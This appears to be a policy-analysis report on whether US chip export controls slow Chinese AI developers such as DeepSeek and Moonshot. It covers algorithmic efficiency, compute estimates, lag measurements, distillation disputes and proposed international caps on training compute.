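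V4.1-Flash also does much better on some tests than on others. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it scored 74.2 percent against 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which requires expert scientific knowledge, it scored 31.2 against 51.8. DeepSeek's engineers have had more success with efficiency than almost anyone, but they don't expect it to be enough. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* acknowledges a gap on the most difficult tasks and expects further progress to depend on scaling up data, model size and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for its successes. DeepSeek had already blamed limited compute in its December 2025 paper.

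DeepSeek's prices also suggest a shortage of capacity for serving users. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) reported in July that the company would double its prices at peak hours. The higher peak rate still applied in September, when a million output tokens cost $0.60 off-peak and $1.20 at peak (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, 2026). Electricity companies also charge more at peak hours to spread demand over the day, so peak pricing is only weak evidence that export controls are the cause.

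### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

Suppose one developer has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000, and both learn of a method that triples efficiency. The smaller developer can now build models that used to require 30,000 chips, and the larger one can build models that would have required 300,000, which neither could build before. Pilz and colleagues call the first gain the access effect and the second the performance effect. The smaller developer has gained a new capability, but it still has a tenth of its rival's compute.

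If the smaller developer starts with a tenth of its rival's compute and never gets another chip, but efficiency keeps tripling every year, it can match the rival's present models in about 2.1 years. If the rival uses the same methods and increases its compute fourfold a year, the compute gap will by then have grown from tenfold to more than 180-fold. Better algorithms can therefore let the restricted developer reach a fixed capability that the restriction aims to deny, even while it falls further behind its rival.

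Pilz and colleagues describe several exceptions. On some tasks, the leader has almost no room left to improve, so others catch up. Software has recognized handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, for example. V4.1-Flash's results fit this pattern, since it matches American models on routine programming but trails them on tasks with more room for improvement. A leader can also widen its advantage by keeping its methods secret, or lose it by releasing its model's parameters, which lets others avoid the cost of training. DeepSeek publishes both its parameters and its methods.

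### How fast costs fall

Estimates of AI's falling cost range from almost nothing to 13-fold a year, mostly because researchers measure different things.

The usual estimate for training comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of hundreds of published models, which implies that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls about threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only about a 2.1-fold fall each year. A developer with a tenth of the compute it needs for a particular model would wait 2.1 years for better algorithms to close the gap at the faster rate, and 3.1 years at the slower one.

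The 13-fold figure comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI in September. Roodman and Bye calculated the lowest cost of running a model to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes that premium.

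This measures inference, so it doesn't show that training has become 13 times cheaper. If training had, a tenfold shortfall would disappear in 11 months. Developers often spend more on training a small model to make it cheap to run. V4.1-Flash, for example, trained on over a third more tokens than V4-Pro. They also train small models on the outputs of large ones, in which case the low price depends on someone having paid for the large model.

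Even for inference, 13-fold may be too high for the market as a whole. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that the quality-adjusted price fell 2.1-fold a year, or by about half. Leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data changed the estimated rate by two-thirds. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to reach a score, so a single unusually cheap model can lower their cost estimate, whereas Zhu's index follows the wider market.

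| What gets cheaper | Yearly factor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training an image classifier to a given accuracy, 2012–2022 | 2.5 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Training a language model to a given performance | About 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| The same, from innovations up to 2023 | 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Reaching a given benchmark score by the cheapest route | 13 | Roodman and Bye |
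| Buying AI output of a given quality | 2.1 | Zhu |
| Buying the same model's output | 1.1 | Zhu |

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use enough extra tokens per task to outweigh the lower price of each token. Similarly, raising V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 lifts its average score on eight difficult benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent but makes it write roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. A developer short of inference chips can therefore serve fewer people at the higher setting.

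### Does finding better methods take many chips?

If the experiments that lead to new methods need a lot of compute, a chip shortage slows the progress that is supposed to make up for it.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, identified 36 innovations behind the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated from the original paper how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. Many of the innovations needed very little computation. The experiments that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight chips. A single H100 could repeat them in a little over a day. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, usually because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be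 checked without training a model.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations a limit on compute would have prevented. A limit of eight H100s would have prevented only about half, as would a limit on operations set at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. Every leading Chinese developer has thousands of times more compute than either limit would allow.

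The study counts only the experiments in the published papers, so it leaves out failed ideas, later tests at larger scale, methods that companies kept secret and everything in post-training. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need 10²⁴ operations, or the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s running for a month. A Chinese developer could supply that much compute for one idea, but not for dozens at once.

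Gundlach and colleagues point to a different obstacle, which is that the largest gains from better algorithms depend on scale. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they attribute 88 percent of the total efficiency gain (on a logarithmic scale) to two scale-dependent changes, the switch to Transformers and a better division of compute between model size and data. The remaining improvements were small.

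By their estimate, the efficiency gain over LSTMs rose about 63 percent each year while compute rose 4.1-fold. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then get a bit less than half the leader's gain from the same change. It might also overlook the change, because a method that works very well at large scale can look ordinary in a small test.

This finding contradicts *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found scale effects of this kind to be negligible. That paper used data from published models, which grew larger as their methods improved, so it is hard to separate the two effects statistically. Gundlach and colleagues avoid that problem by running controlled comparisons, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and they extrapolate to models thousands of times bigger. They also tested nothing newer than 2023.

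A reply from September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), accepts their finding and expresses an extreme version of it as

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 adds nothing. A rival with a T of 100 would go from 1,000 to 2,000 with that last improvement. Under this formula, a developer with a fixed stock of chips eventually gains nothing from better algorithms.

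The same paper offers another explanation of the finding, though. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because their compute was growing. If they had expected no more chips, they would have looked for other methods and might have found them. Barnett likewise thinks that scarcity could shift research toward methods that need less compute.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 chip controls, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models, running them efficiently, adapting them cheaply and using them on small devices. This is some evidence that the controls encouraged work on efficiency, but it is a correlation, and demand for cheap AI could have caused the shift without any controls. Most of these techniques make a finished model cheaper to use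 or adapt, so they do little to help a developer train a frontier model from scratch.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that some problems appear only in large runs. V4's training repeatedly became unstable, and the problem recurred even after the engineers returned to an earlier saved copy. They found two remedies but say they don't fully understand why they work. A developer that never trains a model with a trillion parameters has little chance to learn about such problems or how to fix them. Chinese developers can evidently carry out runs of this size, but fewer of them than their American rivals can.

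### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek does this openly with its own models. For V4, it trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. The controversy is about training on the outputs of American companies' models.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. DeepSeek later said that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not intentionally added such material. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, though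 it attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute over chip controls, and outsiders cannot check its account logs.

If the average exchange contained 5,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 80 billion tokens, about 0.25% of the text V4-Pro trained on. Distillation on that scale cannot replace pre-training. It also cannot explain V3's low number of chip-hours, which follows from the model's size and the amount of training data.

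Training on outputs from another company's frontier model could explain a larger part of the models' quality. Post-training uses much less text than pre-training, and good examples of a model reasoning through a problem or using software tools are expensive to produce. Post-training took 0.2 percent of V3's chip-hours, and DeepSeek reports that material from R1 notably improved V3's reasoning. A frontier model's outputs could help in the same way, and would save a developer many of the experiments needed by the company that built the model. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress came from such outputs.

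This kind of copying depends on a stronger model that someone else has paid to train. That model's owner can block accounts, hide the model's intermediate reasoning, or keep its best model for internal use. Developers can surpass the original model in areas where a computer can check answers, such as mathematics and programming, by training the copy on its own attempts, but this takes a lot of inference compute.

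### How much of the shortfall algorithms can cover

Given time, better algorithms can make up for most or all of a compute shortfall if the target capability stays fixed. At the measured rates of algorithmic progress in training, a developer with a tenth of the necessary compute needs two to three years to reach the target, and one with half of it needs 8 to 11 months. Distillation could shorten the wait if another company has already built a model with that capability.

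Better algorithms cover much less of the gap to a leader that is still growing. Software for weak hardware is the clearest exception, because a developer with fast links between its chips has little use for a way around slow ones. But such software can only bring chips closer to their theoretical speed. If Huawei's chips reached 40 percent of that speed in training instead of 30, they would deliver a third more useful compute, which would shrink a tenfold gap to 7.5-fold. That would save the follower about three months if frontier compute triples every year and the follower copies nothing. A secret method that doubled efficiency would save about eight more, until the leader found it too.

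Better algorithms help most with serving users. V4.1-Flash stores a quarter as much data per token in fast memory as V4-Flash did, so the same memory can hold about four times as many long conversations. Rivals can adopt this design too, but that doesn't reduce the benefit to a company that wants to serve a given number of customers. The saving lasts only if those customers don't start asking for longer and harder tasks.

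A small team could make a discovery as important as the Transformer, which could make these estimates wrong. If a Chinese developer made such a discovery and kept it secret, it could move ahead of rivals that have several times its compute. This is less likely because DeepSeek tends to publish its methods and researchers move between companies.

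## How far behind the restricted developers are, and whether chips are the reason

Chinese developers have combined domestic, smuggled and rented chips with more efficient methods, so the effect of the controls depends on all of these together.

### How much compute China has

Before the November 2026 rule on remote access, China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by ChinaTalk's count of every chip that Chinese companies had bought, made, smuggled or rented.

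| Source | H100e (median) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese chips. Alibaba's chip unit is second, with a tenth as much. Over half of China's compute came from smuggling and rental, the two sources with the least certain figures. Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling would raise China's total to about 3 million.

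A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from demand, without knowing the first result. Running China's chatbots, business services, recommendation systems and surveillance would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Servers need spare capacity for peak hours, so the analyst assumed they are 55 percent busy, which raises the requirement to 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 560,000. The analyst then assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are in service, which gives a total of 2.8 million, the same as the first estimate.

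The two results match so closely partly by luck, because the 20 percent is a guess. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million. It would also be strange for four-fifths of the chips to sit idle in a country whose companies pay smugglers several times the normal price, unless most of the idle chips are too slow or too scattered for frontier work.

The training estimate is more relevant to frontier models. If it is right, less than 5% of China's compute is set aside for training, so a developer's priority in getting compute can matter more than the national total.

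Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled and rented chips, as well as Chinese chips from companies other than Huawei. ChinaTalk estimates China's total from all sources at about 14 percent. Five American companies own more than 70 percent, about five times that total. Google alone has the equivalent of around 5 million H100s.

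Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In its December 2026 scenario of strict enforcement, the ratio of US to Chinese compute doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. ChinaTalk's figures make this plausible, since China would have had slightly less than half as much compute without smuggled and rented chips. Across Rhodium's scenarios, the ratio in 2030 ranges from 3 to 17.

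Ratios for new chips alone can be much larger. The Institute for Progress earlier projected that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any chips. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a weaker relative of the B300, the ratio would fall below 4.

### How to measure a lag in months

A lag in months is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this lag for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Raschka counts the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. Scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November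 4, 2026, matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier.

By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag measured this way rises by a day every day and drops when the follower releases something better, so a single reading can mislead. Raschka also dates open-weight models by the release of their weights, which can come after the model itself. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release its weights on July 27, so using the announcement date would shorten its lag by about 11 days.

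Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, while the best American model at the time had 154.0. At 14 points a year, that 9.4-point gap is about eight months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had roughly V3.2's score in March 2025, which also puts the lag at about eight months.

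The two methods don't always agree. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been on average 8 points and four months behind the closed ones. At the leaders' longer-term trend of 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months. Both figures can be right if the leaders have recently been improving faster than that trend, because the same gap in points then equals fewer months.

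The US government's AI testing center, CAISI (2026), uses a method from school testing. It assumes that the chance of a model solving a task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then expresses ability on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

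### The lag since 2023

In 2023, open-weight models were well behind even OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. SemiAnalysis scaled the scores from that period so that the best result was 100, and Meta's Llama 2 got 39.9 while GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 nearly equaled OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 on the same scale while GPT-4o scored 95.5.

| Chinese model | Date | Lag | Measurement |
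|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | Raschka |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | About 8 months | Calculated from Epoch AI's index |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |

Raschka's estimates of how far Chinese models lag have fallen. CAISI's have not clearly fallen, and its chart shows the United States roughly eight months ahead over the whole period. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Its estimate for open-weight models in general rose from three months in an earlier analysis to four in 2026.

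Political estimates of the American lead have also fallen. Before Kimi K3, American policymakers took comfort in a lead of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the Commerce Department that the lead was potentially only three to six months.

If Chinese developers' compute had stopped growing in 2023, their lag would, by the simple formula, have grown by a year every year. No measurement shows anything like that. Up to November 2026, therefore, the controls hadn't capped the capability of China's best models, although they may have held it below what it would otherwise have been. All of these models came out before the rule on remote access took effect.

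Extrapolation has also failed to predict when open models would catch up. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin used a chart like Raschka's to forecast the date, but on that day Raschka found open models still 93 days behind.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage of the score. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's figure of 2.7 percent. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9 percent for May and 6 percent for June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent for October. These figures come from different sources and don't form a single series.

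Percentages also make the gap look small when both models score near the top of a test. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 got 96 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions right and V4 Pro got 90 percent, so V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes.

### Benchmark scores, difficult tasks and users

Developers choose which results to publish. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. CAISI is part of the department that writes the export controls, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

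| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (unpublished test) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (partly secret test) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The gaps are widest on the last three tests, two of which use tasks that aren't public. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers may have trained on public questions or on similar ones, deliberately or not.

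Kimi K3 also had mixed results. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But in a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, it scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI found that it was still better at this than the previous best open-weight model. A low score in one field may reflect what a developer chose to train for, so it isn't direct evidence of a compute shortage.

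Long tasks are a harder test of whether a model can do useful work. The research group METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a person. From METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long, but the length that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though that projection is unreliable given how Dborin's prediction turned out. The lag on long tasks doesn't seem larger than the lag on Epoch AI's general index.

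A developer can have an excellent model but too few chips to serve everyone who wants to use it. If ChinaTalk's estimate of inference is right and demand grows fivefold in 2026, China will need at least about 2.3 million H100-equivalents for inference. Adding Huawei's 2026 output to the earlier total gives China roughly 3.7 million, so more than 60 percent of all Chinese compute would have to be used for inference, three times the share ChinaTalk assumed. That would explain why developers with strong models keep turning away customers.

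Prices don't show this shortage clearly, because DeepSeek can sell answers cheaply and still be unable to meet demand. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

### Why a large compute gap goes with a short lag

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but far behind them in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. This is surprising if compute matters so much, because the simple formula gives a delay of about 20 months for a sixfold compute gap when frontier compute triples every year. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was also surprised that the leading closed models hadn't pulled further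 ahead of open ones, according to a summary by 4o4-ai.

Shared methods account for much of the difference. If Chinese developers get each new method as soon as the leaders do, and methods improve 3.5-fold a year, a sixfold gap causes a delay of only about nine months. That is close to the eight months CAISI measured, but the agreement deserves limited weight because the formula should use the gap between the best developers on each side, and the sixfold figure compares national totals.

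DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 allow a more direct comparison because CAISI found them about equally capable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a figure it labels speculative. V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ before post-training, roughly a seventh as much. Eight months of progress at 3.5-fold a year would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.3. The remaining factor of three may come from distillation, DeepSeek's own improvements or an error in one of the estimates.

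Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credit the companies' efficiency. This practice, known as distillation, fits particularly well with the pattern in Epoch AI's data since 2023, in which Chinese models have often come close to the frontier but every model at the frontier has been American. If distillation is important, a crackdown on it should lengthen the lag even if the supply of chips stays the same.

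Diminishing returns are another common explanation for the short lag, but the formula already includes them. They explain why a sixfold gap produces a lag of months or a couple of years instead of decades, but not why the measured lag is shorter than 20 months.

Developers also differ greatly in how much they get from their compute. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. Later that month, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that took about a hundredth as much. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index and Qwen3 scored 145.3, a difference equal to about two months of frontier progress and well within the margin of error. Even if developers shared all their methods, a hundredfold gap in compute should have been worth about two years of progress. Either the index failed to measure much of what Grok 4 could do, or xAI used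 its compute much less efficiently than Alibaba did.

The lag looks short partly because some benchmarks overstate how capable the restricted developers' models are. The measured lag differs by about four months between public and private tests, and V4 Pro's lag was six months longer on CAISI's tests than on DeepSeek's own. Estimates of how much one model improves on another can also differ. Epoch AI's index put Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 6.5 points above DeepSeek-V3.1, which is equivalent to nearly half a year of frontier progress, but CAISI found only a modest improvement. Lambert thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

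Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. If American companies hold models back three months longer than Chinese ones do, the lag between the models each side can use internally is three months longer than the publicly measured lag. Outsiders can't measure this difference. It matters more as developers use their own models for research, since an unreleased model can already be helping to build the next one.

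Some effects of the controls may not have appeared yet. A doubling of the compute gap in 2027, as in Rhodium's strict scenario, would add about eight months to the lag if Chinese developers copied nothing, and between three and four if they got every method immediately. The added lag would appear in new models only after another round of experiments and training. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, citing both the export controls and the crackdown on distillation. That would be three times the December lag by Raschka's measure, but almost no change by CAISI's.

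### Are chips the reason?

The lag could come from a shortage of chips or of money. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, blamed chip bans in 2024 and said that money had never been the problem. DeepSeek has since complained about limited compute in its technical papers too, where excuses are less expected than in an interview. But developers have reasons to understate their computing power. The second ChinaTalk analyst raised DeepSeek's reported training hours by half because a low figure makes a company look efficient and draws less attention to where its chips came from.

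Liang's remark may also be out of date. In July 2026 DeepSeek held its first funding round with institutional investors. A company that couldn't get more chips at any price would have less use for outside money, so the round suggests that DeepSeek expected money to help. Yet Liang reportedly told the same investors that DeepSeek, in Cunningham's words, "had been allocated" its roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which would cost $320 million at $20,000 each. An allocation suggests that somebody was rationing the chips, and a higher bid might not have got DeepSeek more.

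Moonshot's finances are also mixed evidence on whether it is short of chips or money. Investors offered more than the $3.5 billion it took in its funding round. It was also turning away new subscribers, as one would expect of a company with more money than chips. But even without export controls, $3.5 billion would buy only about 117,000 H100-equivalents at $30,000 each, or 2 percent of what Google has.

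Revenue pays for later generations of models. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year in August 2026, so Moonshot's funding round equals less than three weeks of it. Suppose Chinese developers together earn a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and compute budgets follow revenue. With unrestricted access to chips, they would then have a tenth of the compute and be about a year behind, even with full copying. The measured lags are shorter, so investors and rich parent companies must be making up for some of the missing revenue.

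A developer without enough chips to serve new customers also loses revenue, and with it part of the budget for its next model. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that the long-run contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability. He also suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. If so, a shortage of inference chips could eventually make a developer's models worse, even if it had enough chips for training.

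The AI Futures Project's tentative figures for 2025 suggest that, if methods were fully shared, the higher chip prices caused by the controls would delay Chinese companies by about two and a half months, and their smaller budgets would delay them by about seven. The total is close to CAISI's figure of eight months. If the budgets are small for reasons unrelated to the controls, chip restrictions account for only about a quarter of the lag. They could account for most of it if McGuire is right that Chinese companies spend less because they can't get the chips.

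Developers that the controls don't restrict can also be far behind. Amazon owns some of the world's largest data centers, but its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1, 2026. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. In May 2025, the French developer Mistral released a model that scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, a level American models had reached about eight months earlier. A DeepSeek model from the same month scored 141.8 and was five to six months behind. Having plenty of chips isn't enough to put a developer at the frontier, but these cases don't show how well Moonshot or DeepSeek would do with more chips.

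The Chinese government is responsible for part of any shortage. If the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong had entered the mainland, they would have added about a fifth to ChinaTalk's total. At the rates used above, that increase is worth about two months without copying and one month with it. The effect on a leading developer could be larger, because H200s are much better for training than most of the chips China has.

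Chips are probably one important cause of the lag, and the controls one important cause of the chip shortage, but the evidence doesn't show precisely how much each contributed. There is also no baseline from before the controls, because Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first broad ones took effect. Chinese models may already have been just as far behind.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

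Company accounts would help most in telling whether Moonshot is short of chips or money. The company is discussing a last funding round before a stock market listing, and a prospectus would normally disclose its cash, revenue and spending on compute. If Moonshot has billions of dollars in the bank but is still turning customers away, that would point to a shortage of chips. If it spends nearly everything it raises on compute and still has too little, its budget is at least part of the problem, and the next thing to check is how much more it pays per H100-equivalent than its American rivals do.

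A sudden change in supply would also help show whether chips are the reason. If Beijing let the H200s in, particular companies would receive them on particular dates, so their models could be compared with those of Chinese developers that got none. If chips are the constraint, the recipients' models should close more of the gap with American ones within a generation or so. If they didn't, something other than chips would be holding them back. The loss of rented compute after the November rule allows the opposite test, of whether developers that lost access fall further behind.

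The crackdown on distillation is happening at the same time as the restrictions on rental, so its effects need to be tested separately. Losing access to American models should hurt most soon after a new one appears, when there is most to copy. Losing chips should have a longer-lasting effect, reducing how many models a company can train and how many users it can serve. The crackdown is the more likely cause if Chinese developers keep releasing models as often as before but each starts further behind. A chip shortage is more likely if releases become rarer and waiting lists grow.

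Repeated tests on private benchmarks would make all these comparisons more reliable. CAISI has tested DeepSeek and Moonshot models with the same general approach, and a new round in 2027 could show whether its estimate of an eight-month lag has changed. Public indexes can't reliably show this, because a developer under pressure can keep its benchmark scores up after other parts of its work have declined.

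## Safety goals that need a limit on the best-funded developers

Some AI safety proposals depend on stopping even the richest developers from building certain systems, or from building them too soon. If chip restrictions only raise these developers' costs, the restrictions can't enforce a ceiling on training runs or keep a dangerous capability away from everyone, though they can still provide some time for safety work.

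### A ceiling on training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, thinks that nobody knows how to build artificial superintelligence safely. By this it means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would postpone such systems, perhaps for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits:

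| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took nearly ten times as many operations as the treaty would allow. The treaty would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

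The idea of a compute limit predates this draft. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, added an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improved. Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that would work through control of the chip supply or limits built into the hardware.

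A price increase can't replace such a ban. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed, which costs $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Even at a hundred times that price, Moonshot's latest funding round would pay for 25 such runs. Most of the estimates of what Chinese developers pay are below six times the normal price.

If the ceiling is higher, raising costs can keep developers below it for a while. Suppose a developer can barely afford a training run, and restrictions then make it five times as expensive. If the developer's budget doubles every year, it can afford the run again after about 2.3 years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, it can build an equally capable model after about 11 months.

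Better algorithms would weaken a true ceiling too. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest cluster they could safely leave unmonitored would shrink by two-thirds every year, from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. The treaty therefore also bans research that advances general AI, much of which, as Barnett found, would still be possible under compute limits alone. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

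The treaty may already be too late in one respect. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could automate much of AI research. After that point, they write, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which is more intrusive. By September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that AI's ability to build its successors had begun to speed up the field.

### Keeping a capability out of everyone's hands

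Some capabilities would be so dangerous that safety depends on nobody having them. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a halt has to cover all countries. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

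Higher costs reduce the number of developers that can build a dangerous system, but it takes only one developer to build it. Suppose ten developers can afford it, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one does is 65 percent. If restrictions price out eight of them, the chance falls to 19 percent. This is a large reduction, but a substantial risk remains. The two remaining developers are the richest, but not necessarily the most careful. In reality, developers' decisions depend on each other, since a developer is more likely to go ahead if it expects a rival to.

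*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes a similar problem with a voluntary slowdown. If one major developer refuses to join, almost all of the risk remains.

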